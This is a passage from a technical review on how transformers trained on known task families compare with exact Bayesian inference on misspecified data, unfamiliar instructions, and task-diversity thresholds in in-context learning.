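The architecture can also predictably determine behavior that training leaves open. Müller and colleagues give the example of a network built to respond identically when its input shifts position, which it does even if no shifted input appeared in training.

### Possible but very improbable data

Exact Bayes gives a posterior for a dataset with a tiny probability but not for one with zero probability. A network's training data will usually include neither kind, which may be why Müller and colleagues' transformer for step functions fell back on copying the nearest point when the data were improbable.

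The data were points on two flat levels, and moving the levels further apart made the data less probable. The exact posterior predicts a gradual rise between the last point on one level and the first on the other, because the step could be anywhere in that gap. Copying the nearest point instead produces a sudden jump halfway. Copying is a reasonable shortcut for functions that are flat almost everywhere, but it discards the uncertainty about where the step is.

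In another test, the transformer's departure from Bayes improved its predictions. Given many points from a sloping sine wave, the exact posterior over sine waves and sloping lines stops predicting the right shape, but the transformer kept predicting a sloping sine wave. None of the prompts was longer than those in training, so unfamiliar length cannot explain the difference.

Networks can also make the same errors. Müller and colleagues compared the eight best transformers from a search over sizes and training settings. As the slope increased, all eight predicted larger waves than the exact posterior did. Networks with similar architectures may therefore behave similarly even where the loss leaves their behaviour undetermined.

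Results with small transformers on misspecified data are also mixed. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) found in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* that transformers collapse onto one hypothesis less readily than exact Bayes. In *Learning Source Structure* (2026), however, a transformer trained on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time made the same lasting error as Bayes on a coin that lands heads 40% of the time.

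### One unfamiliar instruction or many

A language model's prompt often contains an instruction as well as examples, and the instruction can be unfamiliar even when the task is familiar. Tong and colleagues describe a speaker of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply". If the training data never paired that word with the task of writing replies, the instruction has zero probability under the intended task. If the prompt is possible under some other task, Bayes' rule gives the intended task zero posterior probability, no matter how many examples of replies follow.

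Tong and colleagues replace this zero with a finite value. A transformer represents the words of an instruction as lists of numbers, called embeddings. They draw a straight line from the embedding of a familiar instruction to that of the unfamiliar one, and use a transformer's scores to define how strongly each point on the line favours one task over another. The scores vary smoothly, so the log odds at the far end are finite. After *N* examples, the log odds in favour of a wrong task are then roughly

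*c* + constant − κ*N*

Here *c* measures how far the unfamiliar instruction favours the wrong task, and κ is the average evidence that each example provides for the intended one. Suppose the two tasks start equally likely and the instruction favours the wrong one by 1,000 to 1, or 6.9 nats. If each example provides 0.5 nats of evidence, the tasks are equally likely again after about 14 examples, and after 30 the intended task is favoured by about 3,300 to 1. Repeating the same instruction beside every example makes no difference in this model, because the copies add no new information.

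When instructions differ from example to example, each one adds its own penalty. If the average penalty is 0.3 nats, the intended task still gains a net 0.2 nats per example. If it is 0.6 nats, the wrong task gains with every example, and a longer prompt makes the answer worse. Tong and colleagues prove that either outcome is possible, so there is no general guarantee for varying instructions. Occasional typing errors are less of a problem because a penalty of 0.6 nats that affects only half the examples again averages 0.3 nats.

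The result for a single instruction depends on the assumed values along the line, because the training data don't constrain *c*. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with a term that is zero at every familiar instruction and can be arbitrarily large at the unfamiliar one. Adding it to a network's output leaves the familiar predictions unchanged but can change the new one to any value. Their theorem therefore covers an idealised forecaster. The bound for an actual network has an extra term for the gap between the network and that forecaster, and more examples need not reduce this gap.

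This gap was measured in five small transformers trained on arithmetic tasks with known probabilities. When an unfamiliar instruction's distance from a familiar one was a quarter of the typical distance between familiar instructions, the largest difference in output probability averaged 0.10 with 64 examples. At four times the typical distance, it averaged 0.56 with 64 examples, slightly more than with one example. The theorem is therefore informative about a network's response to instructions close to familiar ones, but provides little information about its response to distant ones.

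Tong and colleagues also tested whether transformers learn to count repeated instructions only once. After training on prompts that mixed repeated and distinct instructions, small transformers responded to the number of distinct instructions but showed no detectable response to the number of copies. However, each additional distinct instruction changed the response by only about 0.0003 nats, while a single instruction carried 1.3 nats of evidence. The result supports the predicted distinction between repeated and distinct instructions, but not the predicted size of the effect.

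Another experiment used Qwen3-235B, a large language model from Alibaba. The prompts contained 1 to 50 worked additions, sometimes with the wrong symbol. When a multiplication sign consistently stood for addition, the model's confidence in the correct answer recovered with more examples. When the symbol varied between multiplication, division and subtraction signs, its confidence stayed low and unstable. This fits the theory, but the test used a single target answer, and nobody outside Alibaba can check how often these symbols stood for addition in the training data.

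Tong and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, blends of the embeddings for "Perform addition modulo 17" and "Perform subtraction modulo 17". The log probability of the correct answer changed more than five times as fast in the middle of the path between the two instructions as it did near the addition instruction. A model's interpretation can therefore change abruptly even when the instruction's embedding changes smoothly.

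The examples also need to distinguish between the possible tasks. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they don't help choose between them. "Australia → Sydney" rules out "name the capital". In a test that asked for the sport associated with a country, Qwen3-235B was right 60% of the time after eight examples chosen to identify the rule, but only 20% after eight ambiguous ones. Increasing the number of ambiguous examples from two to eight did not improve its accuracy.

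### Combining familiar tasks into a new one

Exact Bayes gives a task with a prior probability of zero no probability after any number of examples, but a network may still be able to perform the task as a series of familiar steps. Tong and colleagues trained five small transformers on three operations modulo 17: adding 1, doubling, and subtracting 3. Performed in that order, these turn *x* into 2*x* − 1, which was not a training task.

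They compared asking for the answer directly with following a three-step plan. The prompts contained up to 64 examples, and the prompts for the plans included the intermediate results.

| Method | Error with 1 example | Error with 64 examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 96% | 97% |
| Plan with the three trained operations | 46% | 0.8% |
| Plan with two untrained operations | 88% | 90% |

The direct method was no better than chance, since random guessing among 17 answers would be wrong 94% of the time. The plan with untrained operations first added 2, then doubled and subtracted 2 in a single step, and then subtracted 3. It also gives 2*x* − 1 in the same number of steps, so writing out intermediate results worked only if the network could already identify and perform each step.

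The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of each step's chance of error given that the earlier steps were right, so one unreliable step can make a plan fail. Tong and colleagues saw this when they asked Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to add seven-digit numbers. Following a plan gave better results than answering directly when the plan used operations they had trained the model on, and worse results when it required additions the model could not do reliably. They supplied the plans, so these experiments do not test whether a model would find a suitable one itself.

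## Do trained transformers follow the misspecified posterior?

The training loss leaves a network's response to unfamiliar data largely undetermined, so researchers have to measure it. They train a transformer on tasks whose exact Bayesian forecast they can compute, give it data from outside the model class, and compare the two forecasts. In most of these tests, the transformer makes nearly the same errors as exact Bayes. Where the two differ, the transformer is often a little less certain than exact Bayes. In a few tasks, small transformers succeed even though Bayes' rule gives no answer.

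*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) provides a baseline inside the model class. Its experiments covered many families of functions, separately and in mixtures. The transformers' predictions agreed with those of an exact Bayesian predictor wherever one was available. In linear problems, the coefficients implied by the predictions agreed too.

### Averages of familiar functions

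Müller and colleagues trained transformers with four or eight layers on finite sets of functions, so they could compute the exact posterior by weighing every function. The inputs lay between 0 and 1, and the outputs had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The training prompts contained up to 100 points.

One transformer was trained only on functions with a single upward step, but its predictions were approximately smooth. The mean of the exact posterior, which averages over the possible positions of the step, was also approximately smooth.

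Averaging also explains why another transformer, trained on waves of one length, predicted a flat line when given points from a wave of another length. The training waves differed only in horizontal offset. If the points leave the offset very uncertain, the peaks of some waves cancel the troughs of others. With enough points spread evenly over the interval, however, the exact posterior concentrates on the one offset that best fits the new wave, and its prediction becomes a wave of the wrong length. A network that matches exact Bayes while the prediction is flat might still not match it as the posterior concentrates.

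The transformer trained on waves and sloping lines could predict a gently sloping wave because the posterior divided its weight between the two kinds of function. If half the weight is on a wave of height 0.2 and half on a line of slope 0.5, their average is a wave of height 0.1 with a slope of 0.25. Because the weights must add up to one, more weight on the line gives a steeper slope but a smaller wave. Longer training brought the transformer closer to the exact posterior, with diminishing returns.

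### A good average that the posterior avoids

In Müller and colleagues' bump example, described earlier, the average of one step up and one step down would fit the data, but the posterior does not use it. The numbers below illustrate why, for data with a level of 0.5 in the left third of the interval, 1 in the middle third and 0.5 in the right third. The misfit is the average extra log loss per point, given the noise level in these experiments.

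| | Left | Middle | Right | Misfit (nats per point) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Large step up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Large step down | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Small step up | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Small step down | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The average of the two large steps matches the data exactly, but each large step alone is badly wrong on two thirds of the points. After 30 points, the odds favor a small step over a large one by about 10⁸¹ to 1. Even if the posterior splits its weight equally between the small steps, their average has a bump only a quarter of the correct height. The transformer's prediction in the experiment was also much too flat.

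The right mixture of a 30% and a 60% coin gives the correct probabilities for the fair coin, but mixing the two large steps gives only the correct mean. On the left, the mixture's forecast has peaks at 0 and 1 and almost no probability near 0.5, where the data are. Log loss penalizes putting so little probability on the observed data, so training on it should discourage this mixture.

The distinction also matters for the sloping wave, because Müller and colleagues report only the means of the forecasts. Aswadi and colleagues give an example of two regression posteriors with the same mean after one observation, where one forecast has a single peak and the other has two. Exact averaging over waves and lines can also give separate peaks, one near the wave and one near the line. A network that had learned to add a slope to a wave would put a single peak on the sloping wave itself. The means alone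 do not distinguish these possibilities.

### Do transformers fail on combinations?

Müller and colleagues present their sloping wave as a correction to *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023). Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on an equal mixture of straight lines and cosine waves. The model predicted either kind of function well, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a sum of a line and a wave, both with substantial weight.

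The two findings conflict less than they seem. Yadlowsky and colleagues also got reasonable predictions when one component dominated the sum, and Müller and colleagues describe their successful case as a slightly sloped wave. The standards also differed, since Yadlowsky and colleagues judged predictions against the true function, whereas Müller and colleagues compared them with the exact posterior. A network that predicts a flat line for a wave can match the exact posterior perfectly.

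Noise in the data also matters. Yadlowsky and colleagues mainly used noiseless data, so a few points from a balanced combination rule out every line and every wave, leaving all the likelihoods at zero and the posterior undefined. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, noise gives every function some likelihood, so the posterior can still average them. Noise may not be the whole explanation, since Yadlowsky and colleagues mention similar results with noisy data. They did not compute an exact posterior for the combinations, so their results show that the network predicted badly but not whether exact Bayesian prediction would have done better.

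Another of their experiments suggests a departure from Bayes. They trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs, half with 20 nonzero coefficients and half with only two. They then gave it 16 noise-free examples from functions with other numbers of nonzero coefficients. When the functions had about four, its predictions lay between those of two specialised networks, one trained only on the 20-coefficient functions and the other only on the two-coefficient ones. Exact Bayes would use only the 20-coefficient class here, because no function with two nonzero coefficients can fit all 16 examples. The transformer therefore seems to have given these examples less weight than exact Bayes would, although its average error was no worse than that of either specialised network.

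Very rare tasks caused a different failure. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than one in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. As the test frequency moved away from the common values, the transformer's predictions stayed good at first and then got sharply worse. Exact Bayesian inference can still identify a rare task, so this failure comes from the network's approximation of it.

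### Predicting a network's error in advance

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke used exact Bayes to predict how much a transformer would lose on data from outside its training family. Their main test used sequences of 64 possible labels, which can be pictured as the cells of an 8 × 8 grid. At each step, the next row depends only on the current row, and the next column only on the current column. Every sequence has new transition probabilities, with one table for rows and one for columns. A forecaster that uses this structure can learn two 8 × 8 tables, which takes far less data than learning one 64 × 64 table.

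For the test, they randomly reassigned the labels to the cells. The sequence was as predictable as before, but anyone reading the labels with the old grid would see rows and columns that influence each other. Exact Bayes with the training prior cannot represent that influence, so its extra loss approaches

H(*U*′|*U*) + H(*V*′|*V*) − H(*U*′,*V*′|*U*,*V*)

Here *U* and *V* are the current row and column on the old grid, *U*′ and *V*′ are the next ones, and H is the uncertainty that remains after conditioning, in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). The first two terms are the loss from predicting the row and column separately. The last term is the loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The formula depends only on the test source and has no parameters fitted to the transformer.

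The table gives the results for two kinds of source. In the more predictable kind, the transition probabilities are concentrated on fewer labels.

| Extra loss (bits per token) | Less predictable source | More predictable source |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long-run limit from the formula | 0.966 | 2.237 |
| Exact Bayes after 1,024 tokens | 1.039 | 2.299 |
| Two-layer transformer after 1,024 tokens | 1.040 | 2.309 |
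| Two four-layer transformers after 1,024 tokens | 1.034 and 1.039 | 2.300 and 2.305 |

With the original labels, the two-layer transformer's extra loss on the more predictable source was 0.066 bits. Almost all of the 2.309 bits therefore came from reading the labels with the wrong grid, and exact Bayes made the same error.

The reassigned sequence is still an ordinary Markov chain, in which the next label depends only on the current one. A forecaster that counted which label follows which would eventually learn it. A rough calculation suggests that 1,024 tokens, or about 16 appearances of each label, could be enough for counting to help. If every label had eight equally likely successors, counting with one imaginary observation of each possible successor would have an extra loss of about 1.9 bits at that point. The transformer showed no sign of switching to counting.

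The two-layer transformer learned more slowly than the Bayesian predictor early in the sequence. After 32 tokens from the more predictable source, its loss was 0.209 bits higher. With four layers and the same amount of training data, the gap was 0.062 bits. Increasing the network's size brought it closer to the Bayesian predictor, even though that predictor's model was false.

In another test, Feder and Urbanke kept the original grid but replaced one or both transition tables after 256 tokens. Exact Bayes assumes that the tables never change, so it keeps combining the old data with the new. With both tables replaced, the extra loss on the more predictable source at the end of 1,024 tokens was 0.417 bits for exact Bayes and 0.416 for the transformer. For Bayes, replacing both tables increases the loss twice as much as replacing one. The transformer came close to this, with an increase of 0.350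 bits when both were replaced, while doubling its increase from a single replacement gives 0.345. Any forecaster that treats rows and columns separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the match in total loss is better evidence that the transformer behaves like Bayes.

Two further tests used sources from the training family. In the first, certain successors were more likely after every label, and the forecaster had to infer which ones. When a label appeared for the first time, larger transformers used what they had learned from other labels, and their loss was within 0.015 bits of exact Bayes. The second test measured how much a forecaster gains from the order of the labels, beyond their frequencies. After 64 tokens from one type of source, the gain was 0.263 bits for the transformer and 0.262 for Bayes. These results make it less likely that the match on reassigned labels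 was a coincidence between two quite different methods.

### A wrong coin, but with slightly less certainty

Feder and Urbanke also ran a test close to the one Huszár proposed in *A Research Question*. They trained a small transformer on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, then gave it 4,096 sequences from a 40% coin. After 256 tosses, exact Bayes is almost certain of the 20% coin and has an extra loss of 0.151 bits per toss. The transformer's extra loss was 0.130 bits, the same as if it had always forecast about a 21% chance of heads. A transformer trained on coins of every bias had an extra loss of 0.003 bits on the same sequences.

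The transformer trained on two coins had therefore almost collapsed onto one of them, although its forecasts were slightly better than those of exact Bayes. A constant learning rate below one does not explain this pattern well. A tempered posterior would need a rate of about 0.07 to have an extra loss of 0.130 bits after 256 tosses. At that rate, the tempered posterior would not yet have collapsed after 97 tosses and would have been about 0.1 bits better than exact Bayes. The transformer's advantage at 97 tosses was only 0.039 bits, its largest at any length. It behaved more like a forecaster that updates at nearly the normal speed but stops just short of certainty.

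A changing coin gave a similar result. When the bias switched from 20% to 80% after 128 tosses, the exact Bayesian posterior was slow to shift away from the 20% coin. One hundred tosses after the change, exact Bayes still had an extra loss of about 1.1 bits per toss, and the transformer's was 0.17 bits lower. But by the end of the sequence, the transformer was slightly worse than exact Bayes.

### Less collapse, and new combinations of rules

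Ujváry and colleagues compare the weaker collapse they found in small transformers to tempering, and suggest that it may be an advantage when the model is false. Feder and Urbanke's coin results lend some support to this idea, though the effect was small. The earlier example from Müller and colleagues also lends some support, since their transformer kept predicting a sloping wave after the exact posterior had lost the right shape.

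Ujváry and colleagues also tested whether transformers could combine rules that were never combined in the training data. The transformers could do this even when the Bayesian posterior was undefined, which is a problem for a Bayesian explanation. Suppose, for example, that some training tasks reverse a string and others double every letter, but none do both. A prompt whose examples do both has zero probability under every training task, so the posterior is undefined.

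If neither training task can produce "ccbbaa" from "abc", no average of the two tasks gives that answer a positive probability, however the weights are chosen. Tempering doesn't change this, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A predictor that gets the answer right must be doing something other than averaging the training tasks. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that some rational-looking behaviour of language models can't be explained as any generalised form of Bayesian inference that uses only the training data. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a related workshop paper, reports the same ability to combine rules and suggests that transformers learn general algorithms as well as fitting the training mixture.

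The words "only the training data" matter because a Bayesian whose hypotheses included every combination of the two rules would give the combined task some prior probability and could learn it from examples. Feder and Urbanke point to a theory in which a network's architecture, before any training, acts as a prior over predictors. On that view, a transformer that combines rules may still be Bayesian, but with a broader prior than the training mixture. This view is coherent, but it explains little unless someone can work out the architecture's prior before seeing which combinations the network gets right.

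### Which explanation fits the experiments?

There are three main explanations for how transformers behave outside their model class. They may approximate exact Bayes as well as their size and training allow. They may give the evidence less weight, as in tempering. Or they may learn a general method that works beyond the training tasks. The table shows where these explanations predict different behavior.

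| Test | Exact Bayes | Constant tempering | A more general method | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% coin after 256 tosses | 0.151 bits of extra loss | Lower, with a larger advantage earlier | Close to zero | 0.130 bits |
| Reassigned labels after 1,024 tokens | 2.30 bits of extra loss | Similar to exact Bayes | Lower, given enough data | 2.31 bits |
| Sloping wave with many points | Loses the right shape | Keeps it for longer | Keeps it | Kept it |
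| Combination impossible under every training task | No answer | No answer | May succeed | Could succeed |

Approximate Bayes fits Feder and Urbanke's results best. It explains why the transformers made harmful errors of the predicted size, why larger networks came closer to Bayes early in the sequence, and why the transformers failed on very rare waves, which add almost nothing to the training loss. It does not by itself explain why several departures from Bayes improved the predictions. A 256-toss sequence with 40% heads is about eight standard deviations from the average for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Training therefore barely constrains the forecast for such sequences, and an error could go in either direction.

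The test with reassigned labels provides little evidence about tempering. Its hypotheses form a continuum, and as the theory of tempered posteriors predicts, the learning rate has little effect on the forecast once the posterior has concentrated. The coin test is better for detecting tempering because a two-coin posterior gives very different forecasts before and after it collapses onto one coin. The coin results count against a constant low learning rate, but not against every kind of reduced certainty.

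Theory does predict tempering in one setting. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that estimate many hidden rates from observed counts. These transformers receive no information about the positions of their inputs and train on prompts of a fixed length. Their attention layers compute averages, so their predictions depend on the proportions of different inputs and not on how many there are. If such a network trains on prompts of *n* observations and then receives a larger number, *m*, it treats the proportions as if they came from *n* observations, which is equivalent to a learning rate of *n*/*m*. For example, a network trained on prompts of 100 observations would use a rate of 0.1 on 1,000, giving the evidence the total weight of 100 observations.

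This rate falls as the prompt grows, as the coarsened posterior's rate does, so the network can avoid collapse on very long prompts. But the mechanism applies only to prompts longer than the training length, so it does not explain why Müller and colleagues' transformer kept predicting a sloping wave.

Only the combined rules clearly require something beyond averages of the training tasks. Success on them does not imply that the transformer has replaced Bayesian updating in general, since a network could combine rules in one kind of problem and still read reassigned labels with the wrong grid in another. A general replacement would also have helped with the reassigned labels, but the transformers did not use one there.

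All of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial data. Feder and Urbanke's largest model had 26 million parameters, and their coin model had about 117,000. They also trained only one coin network for each prior, so the network's small advantage over Bayes might not recur with different starting weights. Training larger coin networks would take little compute and would test the first explanation, that limited capacity keeps the forecast near 21%. If that is right, a larger network should forecast closer to 20% and predict the 40% coin slightly worse.

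## When does a model learn a more general rule than its training tasks require?

A transformer trained on a short list of tasks tends to treat new data as if they came from a task on that list. With a long enough list, it can learn a rule that also works for tasks outside the list, even though this rule predicts the training data less well. Most of the evidence comes from in-context linear regression, where a task is a slope (or one slope for each input) and the prompt contains noisy data points generated from it.

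### Two priors for one training set

In these experiments, researchers draw a finite list of tasks from a broad distribution, then generate every training sequence from a task on the list. Either the list or the broad distribution is a reasonable prior for Bayes' rule. The memorising predictor uses the list, and the generalising predictor uses the broad distribution. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss because all the training data come from tasks on the list.

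Suppose the broad distribution of slopes is a standard normal, but the list contains only the slopes −1 and +1. Each example is a pair with *y* = *wx* + noise, where *x* is standard normal and the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The two predictors then estimate the slope *w* as

memorising: tanh(Σ*xy*/σ²)

generalising: Σ*xy*/(Σ*x*² + σ²)

The first formula is the posterior probability of +1 minus that of −1. The second is ridge regression, which shrinks the least-squares estimate towards zero, but by less as examples accumulate. The table gives the estimates for typical data, in which Σ*x*² equals the number of examples and Σ*xy* equals that number times the true slope.

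| Examples | Memorising, true slope 0.5 | Generalising, true slope 0.5 | Memorising, true slope 1 | Generalising, true slope 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When the true slope is 0.5, each example adds 4 nats on average to the log odds in favour of +1, so the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on the wrong slope after one example. Its final estimate is 0.5 too high, as far off as its estimate of zero before it had any data. Weights of three quarters on +1 and one quarter on −1 would give the right slope, but the posterior does not stay there. The generalising predictor converges on 0.5, but when the true slope is 1, it needs many examples to reach the answer that the memorising predictor finds almost at once.

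### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two predictors a transformer learns. Each task had eight slopes, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25, as above. They trained an eight-layer transformer on task lists of different lengths, up to about a million tasks. Every training sequence used fresh inputs and noise, so only the slopes were repeated.

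With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor, doing well on the training tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved closer to ridge regression and became far better than the memorising predictor on new tasks. On tasks halfway between two training tasks, a transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorising predictor, but one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

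The change in accuracy was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training for longer. With lists of up to 16,384 tasks, training on more sequences from the same list pushed the network towards memorising it, as one would expect. With 32,768 tasks or more, additional training brought the network closer to ridge regression, on both new and familiar tasks. The threshold for this network therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

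At that point, memorising the tasks would still have given a lower loss. A predictor that knows the list only needs to identify which of the *M* tasks it faces, which adds at most ln *M* nats of log loss over a whole prompt. That is 4.2 nats for 64 tasks and 10.4 nats for 32,768. Ridge regression has to estimate eight unrestricted slopes, which adds an average of about 15.4 nats over 16 examples. The memorising predictor's advantage is therefore about 11 nats per prompt with 64 tasks and about 5 nats with 32,768. The network was trained on squared error, so these figures are only a guide to how much memorising would have lowered its training loss, but Raventós and colleagues also measured a training loss above the achievable minimum. The network had also seen enough of each task, since a standard run of 128 million sequences included about 3,900 from each of 32,768 tasks.

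Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise memorisation of the task list could explain this result. They replaced each task in the memorising predictor's prior with a small normal distribution around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still predicted new tasks better than this blurred version. When they drew the slopes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, the transformer learned the optimal predictor for that distribution rather than defaulting to ridge regression.

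The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It was about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for problems with 8, 16 and 32 slopes, so it grew roughly in proportion to the number of slopes, whereas a list that covers the space of tasks evenly would have to grow exponentially with that number. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold of 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

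Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from Bayes' rule for the actual training distribution. But the predictions closely match those of Bayes' rule with a broader prior. The network has learned a broader model class than the one that generated its training data, so a new task that would be misspecified for the memorising predictor lies inside the network's class.

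### Generalisation that later disappears

A network trained on a list of intermediate length can learn the general rule and then lose it. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* describes this for the same regression problem, using a 12-layer transformer and lists of two to about a million tasks. The table shows how the transformer's predictions for new tasks changed during training.

| Training tasks | Predictions for new tasks |
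|---:|---|
| 2–8 | Never good |
| 16–64 | Improve somewhat and do not get worse again |
| 128–2,048 | Match ridge regression, then get worse |
| 4,096 or more | Match ridge regression until the end of training |

In the third group, the network's error at its best point was the same on new tasks as on familiar ones, but the network finished training between the two predictors. Researchers call this pattern transient generalisation. The training loss can keep improving while performance on tasks outside the training list gets worse, so a network may handle unfamiliar tasks quite differently at different stages of training.

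The same work tested whether networks can generalise to new kinds of function. With ten inputs there are 55 possible products of two inputs (including squares), and each kind of function used a fixed set of ten of them. The researchers trained networks on between 10 and 5,000 of these sets, out of about 29 billion. Networks trained on few sets did badly on functions that used other sets. As the number of training sets grew, performance on new sets approached that of lasso regression, which considers all 55 products but favours solutions that use only a few. Here too, learning the general rule made performance on familiar sets worse, because the networks no longer used information about which sets were likely. Eventually they performed the same on familiar and new sets.

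### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the forgetting by a competition between the two predictors during training. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. They treat training as Bayesian updating about which predictor to use. After *N* training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

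γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − ln 2 × (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β)

Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss. *K*_M and *K*_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate them from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour. The model predicts that the network's output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

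At the start of training, the first term is small and the simpler, generalising predictor has the advantage. The first term grows with training, so memorising eventually takes over if it has a lower loss. Longer lists delay this by making memorising more complex and by reducing its advantage in loss, as in the fall from 11 to 5 nats above. The evidence also grows more slowly than the number of training steps, because networks learn with diminishing returns. The formula therefore resembles a tempered posterior over the two predictors, with a learning rate that falls in proportion to *N*^(−α).

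Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over. If α were 0.5 and the advantage in loss stayed the same, doubling the complexity term would quadruple this time. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the time to forgetting would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and they observed this in networks trained on draws from urns. Wider networks memorised sooner, and their complexity penalty in the fitted model was smaller.

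They tested the model on regression, on a classification task and on the urns. With three constants fitted for each setting across 11 training runs, it accounted for almost all the variation in the networks' predictions, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression. This strongly supports the idea that the networks' outputs lie between the two predictors. It supports the complexity explanation less strongly, because compressed file size is a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to implement. The tests also used sequences from the training tasks, so they do not show that the same average describes a network's predictions for new tasks.

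### Is the threshold permanent?

In this account, memorising should eventually replace the general rule at any list length where memorising has a meaningfully lower loss. Raventós and colleagues instead describe a threshold list length above which more training only strengthens the general rule. They found the same threshold when they trained their small network for four times as long, which supports their account. But Wurgaft and colleagues report that their urn networks drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks.

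Two papers from 2026 also suggest that the amount of training matters more than the number of tasks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), a group of rare tasks shared a tenth of the training data, so adding tasks left less data for each. As the group grew, the network stopped matching the memorising predictor. But when each rare task kept the same share of the data, the network still matched that predictor with up to 256 rare tasks. Increasing the network's width from 32 to 512 units raised the number of rare tasks at which it stopped matching the predictor from about 32 to almost 400.

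*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives when memorising overtakes the general solution in a simplified model of text. The memorising solution's loss exceeds its long-run minimum by about *P*/(2*n*), where *P* is the number of parameters in the training tasks and *n* is the number of training tokens. With 10,000 parameters, this is 0.005 nats per token after a million tokens. If the general solution's loss were permanently 0.01 nats per token above the same minimum, memorising would become better after 500,000 tokens. In this theory, with enough training tasks, the general solution appears first and persists for longer, but memorising still eventually replaces it.

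Nobody has shown this reversal in regression with a list of training tasks longer than Raventós and colleagues' threshold, so their claim may still be right for that problem. The claim may also be impossible to test in practice. If the training time before a network forgets the general rule grows faster than the number of tasks, a network with a very long list could need more training to forget it than anyone will provide. For someone using such a network, a general rule that outlasts any feasible training run is little different from a permanent one.

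The timing also depends on what one measures. In Raventós and colleagues' small network, agreement with ridge regression peaked later for longer lists, but the time to the peak grew only about as fast as the square root of the list's length. Wurgaft and colleagues measured a later moment, when the network was halfway to the memorising predictor. The general rule can therefore begin to weaken long before memorising takes over.

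### The same patterns in the recovered posterior

All these results come from comparing predictions, but Aswadi and colleagues also looked for both patterns in the posteriors they recovered from networks' own continuations. They studied regression, urns with 12 types of ball, and ten-state Markov chains.

The threshold appeared in all three experiments (regression, urns and Markov chains). As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorising predictor's posterior towards the generalising predictor's. Transient generalisation also appeared, with 32 training tasks for regression and urns and eight for Markov chains. In the urn experiment, the threshold was visible in the posterior but not in a comparison of predictions after 16 draws.

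The recovered prior is less informative. With eight regression tasks, it was concentrated near those eight, so the network had learned the list of training tasks. With very many tasks, the list looks much like the broad distribution it came from, so the recovered prior cannot be used to tell whether the network has learned the list or the distribution. The clearest sign of the general rule is therefore how the network updates. When a network trained on eight urns received draws from an unfamiliar urn, its posterior still matched the memorising posterior, which can put weight only on those eight.

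*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained networks for a million steps each on between 8 and 1,024 Markov chains, and found that one of four Bayesian predictors described their behaviour well at almost every stage. Two of the predictors memorise the training chains and two generalise to new ones. In each pair, one predictor uses only how often each state occurs, and the other uses how often one state follows another. A network can therefore generalise to new chains while ignoring the order of their states.

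### Tasks from one region only

In the experiments described so far, new tasks come from the same broad distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, excluded a whole region of tasks from training. Each regression task was a vector of ten slopes with length 1, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole. A cap with a half-angle of 90° is a hemisphere, and one of 180° is the whole sphere.

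With half-angles below about 120°, the transformer did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, it did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy data, the change came at about 135°. Exact Bayesian updating with the cap as its prior could not do equally well everywhere, because its posterior has to stay inside the cap. For example, with noisy data and a cap of 135°, the nearest permitted task to the opposite pole is 45° away, so the posterior settles there and the squared distance between the estimated and true slopes is 0.59. Without noise, the data eventually rule out every task in the cap and the posterior is undefined.

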